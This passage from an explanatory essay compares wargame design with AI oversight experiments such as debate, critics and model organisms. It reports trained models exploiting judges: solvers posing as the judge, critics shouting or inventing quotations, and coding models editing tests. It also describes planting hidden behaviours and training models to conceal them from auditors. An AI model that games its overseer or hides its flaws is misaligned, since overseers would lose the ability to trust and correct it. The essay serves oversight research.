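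These people need not be dishonest. Downes-Martin points out that senior officers have often lost the specialist skills they once had, and that past success makes them overconfident. But he also cites three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The researchers believed they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He thinks all three may apply to anyone with a stake in an important wargame.

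Downes-Martin's main remedy is for the director to question the sponsor in person before designing anything. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't have it yet and when they will leave their post. In one case, staff told Downes-Martin what their sponsor's top priority was, but the sponsor flatly contradicted them when he insisted on a meeting. If superiors still order a change during play, he advises the director to record in the final report who asked for it and how it probably affected the results. Rubel would also like a disinterested body to sponsor or at least analyse important games, with protection for staff whose games produce unwelcome results. He is wary of contractors because they hope for more work from the same sponsor.

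An AI developer that tests its own oversight method is in a similar position to the Joint Forces Command. It probably believes the method works, it may want to release a product that depends on it, and it picks the questions, the judge and the comparison. Suppose debate does badly in the first hundred trials, and the team rewrites the judge's instructions until debate does well. The rewrite may improve the method, just as refloating a fleet may be sensible. But if the team reports only the later trials, readers cannot tell whether it improved the method or adjusted the test until the method passed. Unlike a wargame director, the developer can run both versions again on new questions chosen by someone with no stake in the method.

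### Rules that favour one answer

The ordinary rules of an oversight experiment can produce a result by themselves, even with no pressure from anyone. One such rule makes a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of what a consultant argues, whether it is true or false, and so cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. Under this rule, the judge is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% of cases. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the same judge is right in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of cases.

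Assigned sides therefore make consultancy look weak, and debate look good by comparison. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win for debate under this rule shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Letting the AI choose its side makes consultancy look too strong instead. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored over 90% without supervising anything.

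Experiments in which the AI chooses its side suggest that assigning sides does not explain all of debate's advantage. Debate still beat consultancy in most of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, where consultants argued for their own answers. In 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the AI also chose its side, and wrong answers convinced the judges less often in debate than in consultancy. Both results depend on how often current models choose to argue for the correct answer, and a misaligned AI might choose differently.

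Speaking order matters if judges favour whoever speaks last. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work, also led by Carro, in which alternating turns could bias the judge towards the second speaker. Suppose judges pick the honest debater 80% of the time when that debater speaks second and 60% when they speak first. An experiment in which the honest debater always speaks second would produce a figure of 80%, although the average over both orders is 70%. To avoid this, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, then showed the judge every debate in both orders. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared simultaneous with alternating turns and found no significant difference, but they used only 100 questions and one AI judge, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

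**Two-choice questions** make judging easier in two ways. A judge who knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 65% on average with two options, but only 47.5% with four. The judge also knows that one answer is right, and can find it by spotting a flaw in the other. In the target problem, both answers may be wrong. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a "neither" option and some questions where it is correct.

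In a related test, Carro and colleagues asked some people, after a debate on one pair of statements, about a different pair on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That rise was well within what chance could produce, though the researchers take it as a sign that the benefit carries over. It is therefore unclear whether the debates taught people about the topic or only helped them choose between the two statements debated.

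A **length limit** can favour either side. Refuting a false claim often takes many more words than making it, so a tight limit probably hurts the honest debater. A generous limit lets a dishonest debater hide the weak step in a long argument and tire a human judge. Carro and colleagues chose their 100-word limit to keep people's attention, and did not test others. The nearest comparison is by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who found no significant difference between two turns and four. They suspect their questions may have been too simple to show one, because in the original theory of debate extra turns help only with harder problems.

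The software behind **verified quotations** acts as an umpire that is always right, which helps the honest side. This raises accuracy, though perhaps not on every question, since a judge may put too much trust in a genuine quotation taken out of context. Elasky and colleagues noted in earlier experiments that debate's advantage drops when judges can read the passage themselves, but this does not isolate the effect of verification. Experimenters could isolate it by keeping the text hidden and showing the verification marks to only half of the judges.

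**AI graders** favour answers because of their position, their length or the fact that the grader wrote them, according to evidence cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A bias towards long answers helps whichever debater writes more, and a grader's bias towards its own writing matters most when it compares its own answer with another model's. The choice of models can also determine an experiment's result. In the same paper's simulations, one AI model questioned another about its answers to very hard exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others, so testing a single pair could have produced either result.

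### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want a score that does not depend on how often the AI happens to argue for the truth. They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares how well an AI does when it argues for the true answer with how well it does when it argues for the false one:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that answer. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means that an AI does better by being honest than by lying, and a negative score means the opposite.

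The judge who accepted 70% of everything had an accuracy of 50% or 66%, depending on how the consultant got its answer. If we take the judge's probability to be 0.7 whether the consultant's answer is right or wrong, the ASD is log 0.7 − log 0.7 = 0 under either rule. That score is correct, because this judge gives an AI no reason to be honest. In a debate with simultaneous turns and identical debaters, by contrast, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the AI takes, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the ASD is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy.

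In practice, the researchers replace the logarithms with squared errors, because the logarithm of a probability of zero is infinite. The resulting formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)). The two versions can compare judges differently. A very suspicious judge might believe the honest AI with probability 0.3 and the liar with probability 0.1. This judge's logarithmic ASD is 1.10, far better than the more trusting judge's 0.29, but the squared version gives both judges 0.4. The suspicious judge also rejects most true answers, so a method can reward honesty and still produce unusable verdicts. The paper therefore scores the judge's final accuracy separately.

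The researchers' first trial used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had a calculator. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than both a judge who answered alone and a judge who read a single argument and could not ask questions. The researchers suggest that the conversation itself made GPT-4o-mini easier to manipulate. In debate, ASD was higher when the debaters were more persuasive, but there was no such trend in consultancy.

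The ASD removes one artifact, the consultant's assigned or chosen side, but the effects of the other rules remain. A positive average also doesn't rule out particular questions on which lying scores better than telling the truth, and an AI in training could learn to lie on just those. The researchers also point out that the ASD relies on current models to play a dishonest AI when told to. If the models do this badly, the ASD will overstate how well a method resists a system that lies without being told to.

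## Players who exploit the rules

A badly chosen rule can distort an experiment without anyone noticing. A player who does notice can turn the flaw into an exploit, a way of winning that uses a fault in the rules or the scoring. Exploits are mostly a nuisance for wargamers, but they are often the main result of an oversight experiment, because the experimenters want to know how a capable AI could fool its supervisor.

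### Types of player and levels of rules

Weuve and colleagues take a list of five types of player from the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman:

- Standard players accept the rules and have no particular stake in the game.
- Dedicated players also accept the rules, but with a zeal that can put others off.
- Unsportsmanlike players keep to the written rules and break the unwritten ones in order to win.
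- Cheaters break the written rules too, but secretly, because they still recognise the authority of the rules.
- Spoilsports refuse to take the game seriously and may wreck it for everyone.

A player can change type during a game. Dedicated and unsportsmanlike players may both look for what Salen and Zimmerman call a degenerative strategy, which "ensures victory every time". Such a strategy usually relies on a flaw in the design, which the designer may have accepted as a necessary simplification.

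One naval officer found such a flaw in NAVTAG, a computerised naval warfare game once used for training. The computer normally advanced the battle in two-minute turns, but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. The officer kept his radars off and watched the length of the turns. When they became shorter, he knew an attack was coming, switched on his radars and fired at the missiles.

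Salen and Zimmerman also describe three levels of rules. The written rules of tic-tac-toe tell players to take turns marking squares and try to get three in a row. The underlying rules are the game's mathematical structure, which tic-tac-toe shares with 3-to-15. In that game, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning sets are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals. The third level is implied rules, such as that a losing player may not avoid defeat by refusing to move. Weuve and colleagues warn that many players, and even some designers, confuse the written rules with the underlying ones. In NAVTAG, for example, the turn length was only bookkeeping under the written rules, but it gave players a perfectly reliable warning of missiles.

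A similar mismatch can occur when developers train an AI. The prompt is like the written rules, but training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the reward acts as the underlying rule. This is why the critics that Kenton and colleagues told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so late in training. Implied rules that a human contestant would take for granted, such as not posing as the judge, have even less effect. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. It was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

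### Which exploits matter

If a player's exploit would also work in the target problem, it is a finding about the oversight method and may be the most useful result of the experiment. The designer should remove exploits that depend on the game alone, because they are artifacts. To tell the two kinds apart, experimenters can identify the feature an exploit needs and check whether the target problem has it too. If they are not sure, they can change the feature and run the game again.

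The officer's trick in NAVTAG depends on a clock that changes speed when someone fires a missile. Real battles have no such clock, so the trick is an artifact of the simulation. The coding models in *ImpossibleBench* that edited the tests needed only permission to change the test files. Because coding assistants often have that permission in ordinary work, this exploit counts as a finding rather than an artifact.

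Weuve and colleagues describe players who win a scenario by starting a global war. The designers had not told them to avoid one because they thought it was common sense. This behaviour is mostly an artifact in a wargame, since a real commander would know to avoid a global war, but it would be a finding in an oversight experiment, because nobody can assume that an AI shares the unstated part of a goal. People sometimes disagree about whether a feature of a game is realistic, such as how exposed the fleet was in Millennium Challenge 2002.

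The distinction also affects who has to adopt a fix. Removing an artifact changes only the experiment. But if experimenters add a rule to block an exploit that would also work in reality, that rule becomes part of the oversight method, and developers have to use it too.

### The OpenAI debates of 2019

OpenAI's experiments with human debaters provide an unusually detailed record of players breaking a method and designers fixing it. Barnes and colleagues started with mostly unstructured debates, in which the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to have Mechanical Turk workers judge the transcripts, then compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, but this was not enough.

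The team then stopped comparing averages and adopted its 90% target. At that level, honesty would have a clear, systematic advantage, and the team could see quickly whether a format had failed. They ran debates, worked out how the dishonest debater was winning, wrote a rule to prevent it and tried again. If a format worked, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates or a bounty for anyone who broke it. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation.

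Early on, dishonest debaters exploited the rules by evading questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied within the ice. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, which left the honest debater attacking their opponent's framework instead of presenting a case.

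Barnes and colleagues responded with structured recursion. Both debaters support their answers with two to four short claims and raise objections to each other's claims. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections they face. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Ignoring a question no longer helps much, because it can become the topic of the next round.

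This format led to a new exploit, ambiguity. An argument could have at most 250 characters, which is too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely, so the dishonest debater could claim in later rounds to have meant whatever was convenient. The exploit was partly an artifact of the character limit. But a longer limit alone would probably not have solved it, because judges in the target problem will also have limited time and face concepts they don't know.

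The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know what was said later, so it cannot adapt its answer. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater might ask an early copy whether "the room taken up by the bubble" means room below the waterline. The dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which exposes the mistake, or give inconsistent answers that the opponent can quote. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model, but for human debaters the team had to approximate it with games such as one between two teams of two people.

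Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and it also makes debate more powerful in theory. Without it, debate lets a judge with limited time settle problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

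Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* covers the next stage and describes further exploits and fixes. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression, so the team allowed debates about whether the claims supported the answer. Others could keep asking the same question so that the debate never ended, so debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

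Overconfidence required a change in the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule, each debater instead scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be the case:

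- Honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10
- Dishonest: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18

The honest debater now does better on average, because the rare mistake costs the overconfident one so much.

### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules dealt with arguments that are too large to check. If a debater could not point to a flaw in an opponent's argument, the argument counted as sound. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often produce a long argument with a few errors that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

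They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can quickly prove that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this might choose some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that for a number of this size.

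Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They worry that, as far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying and looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. They wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to reach the right verdict.

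Checking a few steps does not help much. If one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees five correct steps and two debaters who disagree about the rest, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were honest.

Barnes and Christiano considered whether their structured format had caused this problem. They found the same tactic in free-form debates, though it was less clear how much it helped there because the dishonest debater had so many other tricks. The exploit works only when debaters cannot find every error in an argument, which will sometimes be true of any AI with limited computing power. More capable debaters would find more errors, but equally capable opponents could presumably build larger arguments, so the problem seems to come from debate itself rather than the structured format.

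### What theory offers in reply

Theorists have responded by changing the form an argument must take. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true but does not have to find the false one. This works for stable arguments, where small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

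*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of arguments with simpler rules and a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with suitable probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers on her list, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so the rules reject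 the argument.

The paper measures this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two thirds. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so in a debate with *d* levels he exposes a false argument with probability at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of success in each debate, so repeating the debate about 190 times would give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If Alice splits each claim into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

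However, the rules also exclude honest arguments that depend on every step. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known internal structure. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to check. If they are right, the new protocols protect debate from obfuscation only where such arguments exist. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even a protocol that always leads to the right verdict leaves debaters some freedom to influence what else the judge comes to believe.

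### Planting flaws in the overseer

In 2025, researchers used a simplified version of the party game Codenames to study how an AI in training exploits a flawed overseer. A small language model had to give a clue that would lead a partner program to six good words and away from four bad ones. The program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed.

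The model's reward came from an overseer, a program with a flaw that the researchers had planted. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A biased overseer checked all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. In some runs, the researchers also gave the model an incentive to deceive by adding extra reward for clues that the overseer overrated. In the critic condition, the model listed the words its clue was meant to find, and a second model pointed out bad words that the partner would guess first. The overseer then only had to decide whether these objections were right.

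| Method | Flaw in the overseer | True score | True score with an incentive to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| With a critic | None or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| With a critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The negligent overseer working alone did not notice the damage and rated the clues at 4.00 on average, when their true score was 1.73. With a critic, negligence made no difference because the overseer no longer had to search for bad words, but this result follows from how the researchers wrote the program. The critic helped less against bias. The overseer's verdicts were right 91% of the time without bias, 72% with it, and 65% when the model had an incentive to deceive.

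The experiment suggests that one useful way to argue that an oversight method will work elsewhere is to identify what the supervisor does badly and show that the method does it instead. Critics can help people who overlook things, but may not help people who misjudge what they see. Whether this holds outside Codenames depends on how closely human errors resemble the ones planted in the experiment.

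The researchers also replaced the language model with a simple search that picked the best of several random clues. With the incentive to deceive, this search lowered the true score under the negligent overseer to 1.12. The researchers suspect it exploited random quirks in how the guessing program measured similarity. If so, those quirks are an artifact of the experiment, though real supervisors also have quirks.

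### Training debaters against an AI judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) assigned sides to its debaters and asked them about short stories. In the 2026 experiments, a model proposes its own solution and a critic responds to it, which is closer to how developers might use debate. Their results seem to conflict on whether this training prevents exploits or produces them.

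In the study by Kenton and colleagues, a critic stopped the solver from fooling the judge and kept the solver's mathematics from getting worse. Without the critic, the judge gradually began to repeat the solver's steps and accept unjustified claims, and its responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

But the critic exploited the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. It also invented quotations against a deliberately weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless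 designers restrict them.

A parallel project discussed in the paper also trained debaters on mathematics problems but reported that exploitation got worse. The solver's accuracy rose during training, and when the judge was weak, it rose more with a critic than without one. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Each condition had only one training run.

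Kenton and colleagues point out that their problems were harder than the other team's, most of which that team's model could already solve. They think this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues also used tight word limits. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has much more to gain from rhetoric than from finding real errors.

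The two results are therefore more similar than they look, since in both the solver improved and the critic learned to manipulate the judge. Without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw an even worse outcome than the other team. The results differ mainly in whether the judge stays accurate, which seems to depend more on the rules and the problems than on debate itself.

The favourable result is harder to interpret because the solver trained more slowly with a critic. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate they used without one, and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Some of the delay before the solver began to exploit the judge may therefore reflect slower training. Training a solver without a critic at the same slow rate would show how much.

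### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one. Instead of training, it generated many answers and selected those that the judge liked best. For each of 28 questions it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. If the *N* solutions are in order of the judge's score, with rank *N* the highest, drawing *n* at random with replacement and keeping the best one selects the solution of rank *r* with probability

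(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, choosing the solution the judge likes best from *n* random draws with replacement selects the judge's overall favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising *n* therefore imitates stronger training without changing the model.

On programming problems without a critic, selecting solutions more strongly convinced the judge more often but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because in their preliminary runs an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

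Selection limits the solver to answers that the model already gives fairly often, whereas training lets it gradually learn what a fixed critic misses and apply the same trick to every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such general tricks. Its result is therefore weak evidence that developers can leave the critic untrained, but decent evidence that a critic helps at the start. Formal mathematical proofs were an exception, as adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy on them.

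The judge's habits also matter. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairings where debate worked, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. A trained critic can easily exploit such a judge. Before starting an expensive training run, experimenters can measure how often a judge checks claims.

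### An unclear case

The critic that writes in capital letters is hard to classify as a finding or an artifact, because the exploit works only on a judge who is swayed by length and emphasis. If developers use current AI models as judges when they train the next ones, as Kenton and colleagues expect, the exploit is a finding. The word limit then has to be part of the real training method, even though it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

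Nobody knows yet whether the exploit would work on human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates helped people but misled some AI judges, which suggests that results for one may not hold for the other. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that people's own biases undermine debate, but it used only debates in which the bias had already swayed an AI judge. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a bias can affect a verdict, but it can't show how often that would happen in ordinary debates. To find out whether the shouting critic would sway people, experimenters could show them the same critiques with and without the capitals and exaggeration, and compare their verdicts.

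A dishonest critic may not even be a fault. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. When they deploy the model, they keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly. But in their experiment a single model learned both roles, so the model that gives the answers has also practised bluffing. They measured its accuracy at mathematics, which would not show whether the bluffing carries over to other situations. Testing the model's honesty in ordinary conversations before and after debate training would check this more directly.

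## Who plays the misaligned AI

To represent the untrustworthy system in an oversight experiment, researchers usually use an AI model that they have instructed, rewarded or trained to misbehave. This model may act differently from one that became misaligned by accident. It may also notice that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Both problems also occur in wargames, with the people who play the adversary, known as Red.

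### Lessons from Red players

Officers who play the enemy in wargames tend to reason as their own side would, a mistake that Weuve and colleagues call mirror imaging. Others follow the accepted account of enemy doctrine so rigidly that they never do anything unexpected. Weuve and colleagues recommend specially preparing these officers to avoid both mistakes. Oversight experiments run similar risks. A researcher who instructs a model to deceive a judge often describes the deception too, and the model then acts out the researcher's idea of it. A model that has learned to be helpful may also use only the kinds of deception that a helpful model would come up with.

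Red players also need to be roughly qualified for their roles. Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as the US president in a game about reorganising NATO, but not a junior naval lieutenant. People who play far above their rank miss the wider implications of their decisions and tend to focus on the kind of problem they know from their own jobs. Current models are similarly underqualified whenever they stand in for a system more capable than any person. Wargame designers can compensate by giving players "synthetic experience", meaning information and options that help them act competently. An experimenter could similarly give a dishonest debater a list of arguments that have fooled judges before, although the debater might just follow the list.

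The players' motivation also matters. Rubel points out that a wargame assumes players who try to win, or at least carry out their side's doctrine faithfully. If the controllers forbid reasonable moves, Red players may become cynical and stop trying, which contaminates the results. AI models can also play an opponent weakly. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the models' training in truthfulness worked against their assigned roles.

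Players who do try tend to be more aggressive than they would be in a real war. Rubel gives three reasons: nobody dies, no subordinate commanders protest when a player puts them in needless danger, and nobody has to save anything for later because the game ends after the last move. In games about the Cold War, Blue players often lost their amphibious groups (the ships that carry landing troops) after leaving them exposed. An AI agent in a test may also have no reason to save anything for later, since its run ends with the task.

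Weuve and colleagues observe that players often change their behaviour when they think officials from their own service or agency are watching. The same player might be reckless because nothing in the game is real, or cautious because a superior is in the room. There is evidence of both effects in AI models.

### How researchers build a flawed model

The quickest way to create a misaligned AI is to describe the flaw in a prompt, but the model then tends to show the flaw in unrelated conversations too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes when discussing food. Models prompted to have a quirk showed it in up to 12.5% of responses on unrelated subjects, compared with at most 1% for models trained to have it.

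A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study how to detect or repair it. They usually create one by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about that one flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools for finding hidden behaviour. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

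The researchers used two methods to instil each behaviour. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour but did not demonstrate it, such as reports of invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

Many of the models then admitted their flaw when asked, which a competent schemer presumably would not do, so the researchers added a second stage of training. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove whatever gave the flaw away. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made them harder to catch. The 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them.

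To compare auditing tools, the researchers had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its flaw. Averaged over the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Tools that examine a model's internal workings raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group but lowered it by 3.8 points on the harder one. A company that tested such a tool only on the easier models could adopt it and end up with worse audits.

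### Traces of the training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that model organisms can be unrealistically easy to read. They ran ordinary web pages, unrelated to the planted flaw, through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations, which are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They averaged the differences over the first few words of each page and translated the result into vocabulary. They also added the difference back into the model as it wrote. When they did this to a model fine-tuned to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

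An AI investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 organisms. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A tool that does well on these organisms might therefore find nothing in a model that acquired a flaw during ordinary training.

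Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake whatever the input. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts text about the flaw, but it also made some models learn the intended false facts less well.

Szablewski and colleagues examined how much results depend on the training recipe. They built 61 model organisms covering three quirks and seven recipes, and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find in one organism simply because it appeared more often there. One recipe, meant to be more realistic, altered part of the data in the original model's own training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end.

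They used several tools, including an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It led an investigator to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% for the more realistic recipe. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned their quirks only by imitating another flawed model's answers. Most other patterns were inconsistent. Mixing in unrelated data made quirks harder to find in two comparisons, easier in two, and changed little in four. The recipe that hid one quirk best often did not hide another. These were very small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to a large deceptive model, but the variation makes it unwise to trust a result from one recipe.

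Training on synthetic documents can also damage a model's grasp of reality. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, recreated four AuditBench behaviours in Qwen3-14B. The altered models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% for the original. Their preferences between pairs of options also became much less consistent. So if researchers use such documents to train a model to lie about one subject and it then says false things about others, they cannot tell whether the lying has spread or the model has become worse at distinguishing true from false.

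As a remedy, Nutter and colleagues train a version of the model that has not yet had chatbot training on the documents, then add the resulting changes to the finished chatbot. This avoided more than half the damage on average, but in a Llama model the planted behaviour was much weaker until concealment training strengthened it.

### Measuring whether an organism is natural

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for judging a model organism. It should have the intended flaw, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce outputs that look as natural as the original's.

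| Criterion | How Wang and colleagues measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw installed | How often the model shows the flaw when the trigger is present, and when it is absent | Often with the trigger, rarely without it |
| Abilities kept | Tests of general and specialist knowledge, and an AI judge's rating of ordinary conversation | Same scores as the original |
| Natural reasoning | An AI judge tries to tell the organism's written reasoning on mathematics problems from the original's | 50% correct, the same as guessing |
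| Natural activations | Share of the words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the flaw | 0% |

Wang and colleagues first applied these measures to 80 organisms from an earlier project. Each organism used a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and had learned to answer only yes or no. The organisms kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of both losses.

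The retraining also affected the logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among organisms from the *Lottery* project, the logit lens also found more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Narrow training seems to have made some flaws harder to find here by damaging the model, whereas Minder and colleagues had worried that it makes flaws too easy to find.

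Wang and colleagues then trained models with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. To make them more natural, they blended the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the flawed and original models:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed weights

At *q* = 1 the model has the full flaw, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. For a model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1. As *q* fell further, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning came close to the original's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too rare to count as installed.

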